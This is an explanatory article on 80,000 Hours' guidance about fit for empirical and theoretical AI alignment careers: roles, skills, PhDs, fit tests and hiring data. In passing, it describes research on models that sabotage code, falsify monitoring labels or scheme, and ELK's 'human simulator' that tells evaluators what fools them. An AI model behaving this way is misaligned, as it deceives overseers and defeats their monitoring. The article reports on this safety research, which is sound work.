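# 80,000 Hours on fit for empirical and conceptual AI alignment research

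## What does 80,000 Hours mean by empirical and theoretical alignment research?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It publishes "career reviews", articles that each assess one line of work. Its page *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, last modified in September 2026, lists nine AI-focused career paths. One is technical safety research, the search for technical ways to keep AI systems from behaving dangerously. Much of this research concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to aim at what their developers and users intend. The path also includes related work, such as making systems hard to misuse.

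80,000 Hours rates this path "recommended" in its review, *AI safety technical research*. Based on what it calls a medium-depth investigation, it thinks the path may be the best way for people well suited to the work to have a social impact. It also thinks that a person's impact in any of the roles depends mainly on personal fit, meaning how well they are likely to do in the job compared with others who might do it.

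### The two ends of the spectrum

80,000 Hours defines empirical research as experimenting with current systems to learn what will work. It uses "theoretical research" as an umbrella term for conceptual and mathematical work on how to make future AI systems safe, and says most technical safety research falls on a spectrum between the two. These definitions associate experiments with current systems and theory with future ones. The two usually do go together that way, but they don't have to. People often experiment on a current model to learn about later ones, and a theorem about training can hold for models of any date.

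An empirical researcher spends much of the day programming. The duties listed in OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher Alignment Science* include training and evaluating models, and building tests for failures such as reward hacking (when a model scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend) and scheming (when a model covertly pursues its own aims). The role also involves building monitoring systems and studying whether safety methods keep working as models grow more capable.

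The standard example of empirical alignment research is testing a current model for dangerous behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced four case studies of advanced models, from several developers, that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. For a test like this, a researcher usually invents a job for the model, gives it tools such as a code repository or an email account, and leaves an opening for misconduct. The researcher then runs the scenario many times, spends a long time reading transcripts, and argues with colleagues over what should count as sabotage. Repeating the runs with one detail changed helps show what triggered the behaviour. Empirical researchers also build remedies. Another post on the same blog describes a way to confine hazardous knowledge to particular modules of a language model,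 so that developers can switch those modules off.

The most theoretical alignment research may not involve running a model. 80,000 Hours says this research usually aims to find properties that a safe machine learning algorithm should have, and then either design algorithms with those properties or work out how to check for them. One example 80,000 Hours gives is Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it believes.

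The problem got its name from a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict such a video correctly, the system must represent the tampering internally, and this is its latent knowledge. To get at it, the developers add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions, and train it on easy cases where people know the right answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the system has worked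 out into human terms, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only where the video would fool a person, and those are the cases the developers care about.

The report also shows that ARC's researchers worked by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation, however unlikely, in which it would produce the wrong one. After the human simulator defeats the first proposal, the builder suggests that the person who planned the tampering should label the training data, since that person knows what happened. The breaker answers with a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. It would match the planner's labels but miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. The builder then adds AI assistants to widen human understanding.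 The breaker replies that ordinary training might pick up the same knowledge far more efficiently than anything resembling science, so the assistants would be unable to keep up. These rounds involve no experiments, although Christiano and colleagues expected experiments to come later. They worked on the worst case because they feared that a method good enough for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning.

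### Conceptual and mathematical research

80,000 Hours divides theoretical research into conceptual and mathematical work but says little about how they differ. Much of its review draws on a guide that explains the difference, Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022). According to the guide, mathematical research produces a theorem, a counterexample or a new formal framework. Conceptual research proceeds by argument, with mathematics as one very good tool for telling whether a problem has been solved. Rogers-Smith calls conceptual work more philosophical, and says that its arguments are rarely watertight and that it takes more judgement. The guide's examples of conceptual work include ELK, and its mathematical examples include logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

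A problem can pass from one kind of research to the other, as ELK has. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates it using causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what depends on what, including an AI agent's decisions and its training objective. In the paper's main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers' feedback cannot depend on it directly, and the graph has no arrow from sunshine to the training objective. The paper defines an agent as honest if it accurately reports its beliefs, and as "robustly capable" if it acts optimally under every change in the environment. It proves that a training strategy that does not discriminate among robustly capable agents may produce one that simulates the evaluator, even if every evaluation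 during training was correct.

The human simulator was part of an argument in 2021, and there is now a theorem about it. The theorem shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent. Training on such feedback could still happen to produce one, and the theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which the AI has to state its reasoning about hidden variables in plain language and loses score when its stated probabilities are inconsistent. This would elicit only the knowledge that the AI can put into words.

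The work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) now looks more mathematical than 80,000 Hours' description of it. The review presents ARC as a conceptual group that develops alignment strategies, with ELK as its first project. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director describes its agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and using them to detect and correct misalignment. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for estimation on simple, randomly generated neural networks. Such a contest has scores and a leading entry, unlike the game of builder and breaker.

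Others draw the boundaries differently. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to the field with mentors, describes its theory projects as relying mainly on reasoning and proof, and includes the theory of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) among them. This defines theory by its method and doesn't require it to be about future systems. The word "conceptual" causes more confusion, because many writers use it for everything that is not empirical. *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* treats "conceptual/theoretical work" as a single category, and 80,000 Hours itself heads a list of organisations "Theoretical / conceptual AI safety labs". Someone told they would suit "conceptual research" should ask whether the speaker means theorems or essays, because the two can call for different habits of work.

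### Leads and contributors

The second division is between research leads and research contributors. A lead adds value mainly by choosing and directing projects, and a contributor mainly by carrying them out, often as an engineer. Adam Gleave writes in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a lead also decides how to respond to results. Together the two divisions give four roles.

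| | Empirical research | Theoretical research |
|---|---|---|
| **Research lead** | Proposes and directs projects that achieve or explain something new with current machine learning systems | Proposes and directs projects that need a great deal of thinking and writing, and perhaps a little programming |
| **Research contributor** | Carries out experiments that others have proposed, and builds the software for them | Works on problems within someone else's theoretical agenda |

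There are very few jobs for contributors to theoretical research. In May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of such jobs only at ARC. 80,000 Hours found somewhat more in 2023. ARC was the main nonprofit employer, AI companies had a few posts, and universities probably had the most, with PhD students doing the work. Someone new to theory outside a university will therefore probably have to set their own research direction early on, while someone new to empirical work can put that off for years.

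Two other jobs overlap with these four. A professor is a research lead who also teaches and supervises students. A software engineer may contribute to empirical research without doing much machine learning, for example by building the systems that let a team run a model too large for one chip. Employers differ in how sharply they separate leads from contributors. According to Rogers-Smith, DeepMind had separate titles, Research Scientist and Research Engineer, while OpenAI and Anthropic called everyone a "Member of Technical Staff". According to the guide, though, leading and contributing are never fully separate, since leads have to execute and contributors have to make choices.

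### Where the scheme came from

80,000 Hours' early advice in this field centred on the machine learning PhD. Its archive includes a June 2017 career review of that degree and a November 2018 podcast episode, "PhD or programming?", in which two engineers discussed faster routes into the field. The previous review of technical safety research kept the same emphasis. It sorted jobs into research and engineering, with no separate category for theoretical research. Researchers directed the programme, while engineers built the systems and did the analysis, which is essentially the division between leads and contributors. The usual first step was a PhD in machine learning at a good school, though people who preferred engineering could take a master's degree or train in industry.

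That category came from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, whose page of career advice, Shah (2021), *FAQ*, set out the roles in the field. Rogers-Smith reused the list in 2022, describing the section as "almost all copied" from Shah. Some labels may have changed. An AI-generated abstract of Shah's page uses "research helper" and "conceptual" where Rogers-Smith uses "research contributor" and "theoretical". If the abstract keeps Shah's vocabulary, the loose use of "conceptual" goes back to Shah's page.

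Rogers-Smith added longer sections on how to pursue each kind of work, but they are not equally authoritative. The section on theoretical research begins, "I don't know that much about theoretical work, sorry." It relies on a description by Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report. Xu said that most of his work consisted of thinking up good properties for algorithms to have, checking whether algorithms have them, and looking for algorithms that do.

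80,000 Hours was already referring well-informed readers to this guide when it rewrote its own review in 2023, and it now says the review is "in large part based on" Rogers-Smith's work. The passage on theoretical research closely follows Xu's description, which Rogers-Smith had used for conceptual work, but applies it to theoretical research as a whole. 80,000 Hours also softened the main division, describing a spectrum where Rogers-Smith wrote of "both camps". Shah and Gleave were two of the three people who reviewed the new article before publication. The FAQ, the guide and the review all derive from one list, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scheme is right.

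The definitions have not changed since. In August 2026 the review's sentence about the spectrum still had the same wording 80,000 Hours posted in 2023, although its editors had changed "labs" to "companies" elsewhere and updated the names of organisations.

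## Which backgrounds and aptitudes suit each kind of work?

According to 80,000 Hours, a strong software engineer could apply now for empirical research contributor roles, even without machine learning experience. It considers someone who could get into a top-10 machine learning PhD programme to be on track to become a research lead. People with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science will probably suit theoretical research. Everyone needs some quantitative training and should probably enjoy programming. Those who have never programmed can look for related habits, such as breaking problems into logical parts and being willing to try many solutions.

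These matches are based on what a person has already achieved. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* lists the underlying skills, including research taste, which Rogers-Smith defines as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing.

| | Research taste | Knowledge of alignment | Programming and machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Empirical contributor** | Moderate | Moderate | Strong programming; most jobs also need strong machine learning engineering |
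| **Empirical lead** | Strong | Strong | Strong knowledge of machine learning; moderate programming and engineering |
| **Theoretical lead** | Extremely strong | Strong | Perhaps a little programming |

There is no row for theoretical contributors because Rogers-Smith simply referred them to ARC's hiring post.

### Engineering and experiments

Some of the engineering needs no machine learning, such as reorganising code so that colleagues can try new experiments quickly. Rogers-Smith quotes Anthropic's view in 2022 that long experience of writing code was the hard part: "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that." Rogers-Smith advises people who are not already good engineers against aiming for these general engineering jobs unless they could pick up the skills quickly or become world-class.

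80,000 Hours says some engineering roles need little knowledge of AI safety, but it still recommends learning the basics. Engineers have to judge for themselves whether a job does good or harm, and people in this field disagree a great deal about that.

Empirical work needs less mathematics than outsiders may expect. Jan Leike, then a research scientist at DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that an empirical researcher should know linear algebra and statistics well enough to say what an eigenvector is or what the central limit theorem states, but usually does not need to prove theorems (*Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*; Wiblin and Harris, 2018). 80,000 Hours likewise thinks that learning the mathematics is generally much less important than learning to program and getting practical experience of machine learning.

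Empirical leads program less than contributors and need more research taste. Leike compared research to training a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network (the "generator") produces examples and another (the "discriminator") judges them. A researcher first needs a good discriminator, to tell whether the work is any good, and can then learn to produce better work. His way of training this judgment was to read papers critically, asking where each one is weak and how to extend it. He also thought a researcher must be comfortable with questions that nobody can yet answer, and said undergraduate degrees instead select for the ability to understand and remember what is already well understood. If he was right, an excellent degree is only modest evidence that someone would make a good lead.

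### Mathematics, philosophy and judgement

Leike told Wiblin and Harris that people doing theoretical work should be "really, really good at math". Theoretical leads also need the most taste of anyone in the table above, which suggests that mathematical ability is not enough. Rogers-Smith attributes this need for taste to the lack of feedback. An experiment will often show within days that an empirical researcher's idea about a model is wrong, while a flaw in a conceptual argument can go undetected for years. Rogers-Smith also warns that it's easy to get lost in theory that is sound but doesn't help with alignment.

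Mistakes are easier to catch in mathematical research than in conceptual research. Other people can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, though the proof doesn't show that the assumptions fit the AI systems people will build. A mathematician therefore needs judgement mainly in choosing what to prove, while a conceptual researcher needs it at nearly every step. ARC's game of builder and breaker used colleagues' counterexamples as a substitute for experimental feedback. A researcher can also run an experiment perfectly and be wrong about what it implies for later models, but experiments expose many of the smaller errors along the way.

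A mathematician entering the field will probably learn machine learning more easily than an engineer would learn the mathematics. The most advanced parts of graduate mathematics are rarely necessary. Logical induction, for example, came out of mathematical logic but uses fairly standard ideas from it. Once someone knows the basics of a subject, applying them to alignment is usually a better use of time than specialising further. The bigger adjustment for mathematicians may be working on problems that are not yet well defined. People in an established branch of mathematics usually agree on what would count as a solution, whereas in alignment theory finding a good statement of the problem can be most of the work.

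Philosophers don't appear in 80,000 Hours' three matches, although conceptual research uses much of what they learn. They practise finding the weak step in an argument and noticing when one word is used for two ideas, and some know decision theory, which bears directly on how an AI agent ought to choose. They would still need some mathematics. 80,000 Hours says that even the more conceptual approaches tend to rely heavily on formal frameworks, and Rogers-Smith considers the skills for conceptual and mathematical research similar enough that people can try both. Training in logic or probability is therefore a clear advantage for a philosopher. It also helps to end an argument with a theorem or a proposed experiment that other people can check.

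Rogers-Smith adds that theorists should enjoy building "end-to-end" models of alignment, which means reasoning all the way from their own work to an AI system that is safer because of it. Neither degree guarantees that they will. Someone who loves proofs but finds this reasoning tedious might be happier in another area of mathematics, or contributing to someone else's agenda if a position is available.

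People with a theoretical background can move into empirical work. Leike's PhD was mainly theoretical, and he went to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to do more theory. About six months later he moved to DeepMind because he had decided that empirical research was more valuable. He told Wiblin and Harris that empirical safety work was under-explored and that the problems seemed easier to approach that way, though he still wanted other people to work on theory. His first reason is much weaker now. Few people did empirical safety research in 2018, but today the large AI companies all have teams doing it.

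### Openings, mentors and career risk

80,000 Hours' list of organisations gives a rough idea of how much scarcer theoretical jobs are, though 80,000 Hours doesn't give a figure. Outside universities, it names ten organisations that have empirical safety teams or work entirely on safety, compared with three theoretical ones and some teams inside companies. Parts of the list are old. The gap in jobs is probably wider than the gap in organisations, because the ten include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

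The projects on offer to newcomers are a more current guide. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) collects the projects and mentors publicly listed by MATS and three similar fellowships, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labels each with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a bet on a line of research. Anyone choosing between empirical and theoretical work could read the same lists to see who is taking people on. They would have to look at the individual projects as well as the themes, because an interpretability project may involve running experiments or trying to prove a theorem. A fellowship place also isn't a job. Garg had spent several months applying for short research positions in AI safety, mostly without success.

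Rogers-Smith wrote in 2022 that conceptual research was also particularly short of mentors, and guessed that working under a strong conceptual researcher was usually better than a PhD, and a good PhD better than independent work. The shortage matters more in conceptual research than elsewhere because beginners there may have neither a mentor to point out mistakes nor experimental results to learn from. Leike similarly said in 2018 that people who tried early on to be independent safety researchers tended not to be very successful. 80,000 Hours also blames a shortage of managers for making jobs hard to get across the whole field, including in empirical work.

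Rogers-Smith calls theoretical alignment work "much riskier" than work focused on machine learning, because it builds fewer transferable skills and earns less credibility outside the alignment community. An empirical researcher who leaves the field can take a software job. Leike said in 2018 that anyone with a machine learning PhD would easily find comfortable, well-paid work.

The risk is probably greater for conceptual researchers than for mathematical ones. A theorem about learning algorithms can be published at an academic conference and count towards a university career, but Rogers-Smith doubted that a student could publish conceptual alignment work during a PhD. 80,000 Hours mentions the safer route of becoming an empirical research lead first and moving into theory later. This would give a person marketable skills and some experience with real models, but it could take many years,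 and 80,000 Hours doesn't say how often people manage it.

### What Shah and Irving are hiring for

Two recent guests on the podcast described quite different needs. Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, told Wiblin in December 2025 that over the previous year or two the team had come to need more people who would do the obvious thing and get it into the product, rather than people who wanted to work out the ideal method and write a paper about it. In practice, this meant more emphasis on software engineering relative to machine learning research.

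This is because Google has to build Gemini, its main AI model, as a single set of weights that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once. These include following instructions, responding quickly, speaking many languages and being safe. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with any of the others, so a good idea is only the start of the job. Shah still wanted conceptual ability and research taste, because the team has to design good evaluations of its safety measures and avoid tuning the measures to the tests.

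This is good evidence about one team. The difficulty Shah described comes from changing a large commercial product, and a nonprofit that studies small models would face much less of it. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably face a similar difficulty, and they were hiring more than Google DeepMind at the time, according to the episode's summary.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is looking for a different mix of people. In June 2026 he spoke to Reed, another host of the podcast, about Resolution, the research nonprofit he had just cofounded. The episode's summary says Resolution plans to combine excellent mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists with extensive AI automation. Irving wants theorists because he expects a sharp change when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and all the experimental evidence so far comes from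 models below that point. Resolution therefore intends to use mathematical models and scaled-down experiments to imitate the problems that would arise beyond it. A useful result might show that one family of training methods works and another runs into a particular obstacle.

Irving illustrated the danger with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot project from around 2022. The team's model was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but after they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The good behaviour had not carried over to the new task, and Irving fears a more serious version of this failure when models become superhuman.

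Shah is more confident that researchers can use current systems to make progress on the underlying problems, and says that his team already knows most of what it needs to do. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to favour engineering, while someone who shares Irving's distrust of evidence from weaker models has a reason to favour theory. Both could be right about their own organisations. Google DeepMind may need engineers to install known safeguards while the field as a whole has too few theorists. But one new nonprofit doesn't much change the mix of jobs available to someone looking for work.

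### Whether to do a PhD

Leike reversed his advice about PhDs within five years. In 2018 he told Wiblin and Harris that employers usually required a PhD to hire someone as a researcher, and that his team at DeepMind was short of people who had one in machine learning and also cared about safety. He thought the degree taught a set of research skills that online courses didn't. When he returned to the podcast in 2023, by then at OpenAI, he said of the machine learning PhD, "I don't think you need that at all." He doubted that anyone starting one then would have enough time, and told people to work on the problem instead.

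Leike's move to a new employer may explain part of the change. Rogers-Smith reported in 2022 that DeepMind explicitly required a PhD for its Research Scientist posts. OpenAI and Anthropic cared less about the degree as a signal, and their research depended more on engineering at scale. Even in 2018, Leike made exceptions for research engineers and for students whom industry labs hired halfway through their PhDs.

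80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit of a PhD is practice in setting and carrying out one's own research agenda, and says the vast majority of research leads have one. That doesn't show how much the PhD helped, because people admitted to top programmes might well have become leads anyway. Rogers-Smith's guide mentions ten people without PhDs who were doing the work of research leads in April 2022 and clearly deserved funding. It adds that several of them might plausibly do much better work in five years' time if they took a PhD. Many people could instead start as engineers and gradually move into leading projects, but engineers have less time for research than PhD students.

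80,000 Hours argues that the choice shouldn't depend much on when transformative AI will arrive. It thinks the gain from a good fit is probably larger than the loss from a delay, because people differ greatly in how well they suit different roles. Forecasts are also very uncertain. A student can do useful research during the degree, and can drop out if there turns out to be less time than expected.

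The argument from fit is weaker if AI develops quickly. 80,000 Hours presents it alongside the view that transformative AI is plausible by the end of the 2030s, which would leave several years to use the training from a PhD. Irving told Reed that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, though he allowed that it might take 10 to 20. 80,000 Hours says a PhD takes four to six years, so a student who started in 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033. On Irving's shorter estimate, all the useful work would have to happen during the degree, however well the person suited research. Rogers-Smith made a similar point in 2022, writing that PhDs don't look good if AGI is five years away and that delay matters less if it is fifteen.

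Anyone starting a PhD now should care a great deal about whether their supervisor will let them work on alignment from the beginning. A prestigious programme with an unrelated topic is a much worse choice than it was in 2018. The case for a PhD was never strong for people who mainly want to be engineers, and Rogers-Smith says universities are a poor place to learn machine learning engineering.

The case for a PhD is stronger in theoretical research. 80,000 Hours says that a PhD in mathematics or theoretical computer science isn't always necessary for this work, but is fairly common among researchers in industry and nearly essential in universities. Universities probably also have most of the contributor posts, so a PhD on a relevant topic can itself be one of those jobs, with a salary, a supervisor and several years to think. 80,000 Hours suggests studying probability theory as it applies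 to AI, or working with researchers who publish at the conferences COLT (learning theory) or FOCS (theoretical computer science).

Temperament also matters. PhD students spend long periods alone with little supervision or feedback, which some people enjoy and others find miserable. Rogers-Smith suggests that people who can't decide between research and engineering might begin with research, because publications help with applications for both PhDs and engineering jobs, while engineering experience helps less with PhD applications. Rogers-Smith adds that would-be theorists who want to keep the engineering option open would have to avoid theory-heavy topics and eventually do enough machine learning engineering.

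## How can someone test their fit, and what do the tests show?

80,000 Hours recommends trying the work and talking to people who know it. It suggests starting small, with some Python and courses in linear algebra, calculus and probability, then a little deep learning and AI safety. It thinks the best trial for many people would be a job as a machine learning engineer outside safety. Anyone who knows a researcher should also ask for an honest opinion. Rogers-Smith suggests making it easy for the researcher to give a negative answer, for example by explaining how useful it would be to find out early that other work would be a better fit.

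The review also gives some rough thresholds for each role.

| Role | Test | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical contributor | Reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours | Readiness for an interview |
| Empirical contributor (software) | In a few weeks, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one | Readiness to be hired |
| Research lead | Publish a workshop paper as first author and a major conference paper as third author | Readiness for a top-20 machine learning PhD |
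| Theoretical researcher | Could have got into a top-10 PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science by aiming for it as an undergraduate | Potential |
| Theoretical researcher | Shows ARC's four signs of a good fit | Some of each |
| Theoretical researcher | Read about a topic for 10 to 100 hours, then spend 10 to 100 hours looking for new ideas on it | Enjoyment, and perhaps potential |

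The tests for empirical work all measure current ability, so a beginner will fail every one and learn almost nothing about their fit.

### Where the thresholds come from

The replication test comes from *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, a May 2022 post. The team offered it as a rough test for its Research Engineer role, in a list meant to correct applicants who overestimated its requirements. Reproducing a paper means writing code for its method, running the experiments and getting roughly the same results. Three hundred hours would be about two months of full-time work. Anyone who could pass the test and shared the team's interests would probably get an interview. The team might still have interviewed someone who needed 500 hours.

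DeepMind didn't have a fixed bar for conceptual researchers either. In comments on the same post, Shah said that these candidates would have a coding interview, but that he could imagine hiring someone who did badly in it if their conceptual reasoning was excellent. He still wanted them to have some practical knowledge of machine learning, because he didn't trust conceptual reasoning from people who had little idea how AI systems work.

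The Anthropic test closely matches one in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) by Andy Jones, who worked there. Jones asked whether the reader could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work. He liked the question because it was very close to what engineers at Anthropic did all day. 80,000 Hours first asks for a "complex" feature or a "very serious" bug, but further down the same page it drops both qualifiers, which is closer to what Jones wrote. A reader who saw only the first version might wrongly decide not to apply.

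The test is also hard to take because it's hypothetical. Someone who has never worked on a large library can't easily tell which features would be worthwhile or how long they would take to build. Fixing one real bug in an open-source project would be a better test. Rogers-Smith quotes a simpler one from a staff member at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, who thought that anyone able to implement a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) should probably already be talking to Redwood.

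The publication record for research leads is an estimate of what it takes to get into a PhD programme. Rogers-Smith thought that the two papers would give someone a decent chance at a top-20 programme, and that a top-10 programme would require more. In its description of a good match for future research leads, 80,000 Hours mentions a top-10 programme but lists the papers for a top-20 one.

Publishing two papers that early also takes luck and a supervisor with time to help. A capable student at a university with no active machine learning group could have no papers. Rogers-Smith advises people who don't manage it not to be discouraged, and suggests spending a year or more as a research assistant.

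For theory, Rogers-Smith wrote that it is a good sign if you think you could get into a "top" programme, or could have if you had spent your degree preparing for it. 80,000 Hours changed "top" to "top 10". This is the only threshold meant to allow for missed opportunities, but people judge themselves against it, so confident people will pass more often. A lecturer who has sent students to such programmes could give a more reliable answer.

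ARC published its four signs in early 2022, when it had two researchers and hoped to hire one or two more. It said people might be an especially good fit if they were creative, had experience designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts, knew a broad range of mathematics and computer science, and had thought a lot about alignment. Its example of creativity was having ideas for ELK "even if they don't work". 80,000 Hours calls the signs "tests of fit" and leaves out that qualification, which makes the creativity test sound considerably harder. By 2023, ARC had a greater need for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, because its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

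### Two missing cautions

Rogers-Smith cautions that the Anthropic test describes someone the company would hire immediately and expect to be contributing in the first week. It does not test whether a person could become that good. Jones's post was also for engineers who could already pass, or who might be able to after a month or two of effort. Jones had meant to write a companion post on how to reach that level, but found the subject much harder than expected.

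The second caution concerns the theory exercise, which in Rogers-Smith's version involves reading about a topic for around 50 hours and then spending around 50 hours trying to say something new and interesting about it. Rogers-Smith advises readers, "Don't update too much if you don't have much to say." The main purpose is to find out whether they enjoy the work and whether it feels productive.

80,000 Hours' review included neither caution in August 2026. It does say that enjoyment can follow expertise, and that people should take some time to learn and practise before switching to something else entirely, which would help a discouraged beginner a little. But someone who spent 100 hours on ELK and came up with nothing would not learn from the review that this is normal. The omission matters more because the review allows as little as 10 hours for each half of the exercise, which is barely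 enough to read the ELK report properly and some of the replies to it.

80,000 Hours also sounds more certain about theory than its main source. Rogers-Smith writes "I don't really know, sorry" about how to test fit for conceptual research, and again about mathematical research. The suggestions that follow are sensible, but they are Rogers-Smith's guesses from 2022, with some help from Shah. One is to read and summarise a particular researcher's work. The review suggests this too, but leaves out the guide's aim, which is to understand how that researcher sees the whole problem. This might be a better first exercise than looking for new ideas, because the researcher can say whether the summary is right.

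### An illustration with 200 hours

Suppose a mathematics graduate who knows basic Python has 200 hours and splits them equally between a small replication and a theoretical question.

The graduate chooses to replicate "grokking", one of the easier projects on Rogers-Smith's list. In grokking, a small neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. The graduate spends the first 40 hours learning PyTorch, a common library for building neural networks, and the remaining 60 writing and debugging the code.

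If the network eventually behaves as the paper describes, the graduate has shown that they can learn this kind of programming and has good reason to try something harder. They have not passed DeepMind's test, because this paper is unusually small. They also haven't shown research taste, since somebody else chose the question. A short follow-up experiment of their own would reveal more about their taste. If an AI agent wrote most of the code, a working result shows very little about the graduate's own programming.

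A failed replication is weak evidence about ability, because DeepMind allowed a few hundred hours for people who were already applying for engineering jobs. The graduate would learn more by asking whether they were finding bugs faster by the end and whether they wanted to keep going. Someone who still dreaded opening the code after 100 hours, even on days when the work was going well, has good reason to doubt that they would enjoy an engineering job.

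The graduate spends the theoretical half on ELK, reading for 50 hours and then taking another 50 to propose ways to train an honest reporter and look for cases where each proposal fails. Having no proposal left at the end is weak evidence of a poor fit, for the reason Rogers-Smith gives. Finding the flaws without help would be encouraging, because finding counterexamples is much of the work. A proposal that still seems to succeed is harder to interpret, because it might be a good idea or might have a flaw that an experienced researcher would see in five minutes. The graduate can't tell which from the exercise alone, so they need to show the proposal to someone.

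The graduate will most likely end up with a working replication and no new theory. This wouldn't show that they are better suited to empirical work. Only the replication had a known answer, so most people would get the same result, including many who would make good theorists. It is fairer to compare how much the graduate enjoyed each half, though they may have enjoyed programming less simply because they were new to it.

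### How employers select people now

Google DeepMind's safety team has changed what it tests, and now mostly cares how productive someone will be with strong coding agents (Farquhar and Shah, 2026, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*). Applicants may use agents without limit in every engineering interview, and the team expects that most who choose not to will fail. The post doesn't mention reproducing a paper. Someone preparing for these interviews should therefore practise directing an agent and catching its mistakes, which replicating a paper entirely by hand would not teach.

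Applicants send a CV and, ideally, a short note in plain language on why they would be a good fit and why they want to join. After a short screening interview, a fairly small number have about four more interviews on a range of topics, and a very small number then meet particular teams. The process usually takes at least a couple of months. Farquhar and Shah say the screening interview is designed not to reward heavy practice.

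Yong and Joseph write in *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* that interviews are not standardised across employers and can differ even between teams in one organisation. They know these interviews through the fellowship programmes that send people into the field. An interviewer might ask a candidate to design a test for deception in a model, name alignment problems that other people neglect, or explain what they would change about their own past project. The interviewer may also push back to see whether the candidate can tell a good objection from a bad one. None of the thresholds in 80,000 Hours' review tests this directly. A person could practise by writing up a replication and asking a researcher to argue with it.

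Theoretical researchers often go through a long trial. Most of ARC's team members first joined as visiting researchers, usually for ten weeks, so that both sides could check the fit. ARC also hires people directly into permanent posts, but expects much more of those candidates. It looks mainly for a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science, and treats experience of empirical machine learning as a plus.

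Competition is severe even for temporary places. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, roughly one in 18. Language models graded the early stages, and mentors then ranked the remaining applicants. In *job diary* (2026), someone about to finish a PhD describes finding a job in alignment as "super challenging" and reports learning from fine-tuning language models how much safety research depends on engineering. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that meeting a threshold from 2021 or 2022 may no longer lead to an interview.

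### Whether the tests predict success

No published study seems to have followed people who tried these tests to see how their research turned out. The closest evidence is MATS's May 2026 analysis of five cohorts of applicants, which was made to improve MATS's own selection and covers different tests. Much of it looks only at which applicants mentors ranked during selection, but a few parts compare application data with the ratings mentors later gave fellows during the programme.

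The clearest result comes from MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, which examines a standard coding test in three cohorts. A randomly chosen accepted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78% of the time. Among accepted applicants, however, scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings. The rank correlations were -0.11, -0.18 and 0.02, where 1 means both measures rank people in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

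MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right for MATS, but it doesn't show that programming ability is unimportant. Only admitted applicants received ratings, so the result doesn't show how the rejected ones would have done. Anyone admitted with a poor coding score was also probably strong in some other way, which would hide some of the advantage of being a good programmer.

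Combining several features of the application helped only somewhat. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that they accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. Each figure rests on fewer than 70 people, so some of the apparent predictive power is probably due to chance. The ratings are also a rough measure of research ability. Mentors scored four qualities, but MATS found that the scores rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed one overall impression. MATS thinks applications can at most identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the strongest applicants is largely guesswork.

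The evidence for the publication test is slightly better. MATS calls its reviewers' assessment of publication record the most consistent signal across cohorts and recommends keeping it. This gives some support to using papers to judge future leads, though doing well in a fellowship of a few months is very different from running a research agenda.

Two other tests come closer to the actual work. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares applicants' overall MATS scores with their results on a five-hour research engineering task set by Anthropic and OpenAI. The correlation among 87 people was 0.05 (95% confidence interval -0.17 to 0.26). These people had all passed several earlier stages, which would shrink any correlation, so the two scores may agree better among applicants in general. But a good score on one didn't guarantee a good score on the other, even though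 both were meant to identify promising researchers.

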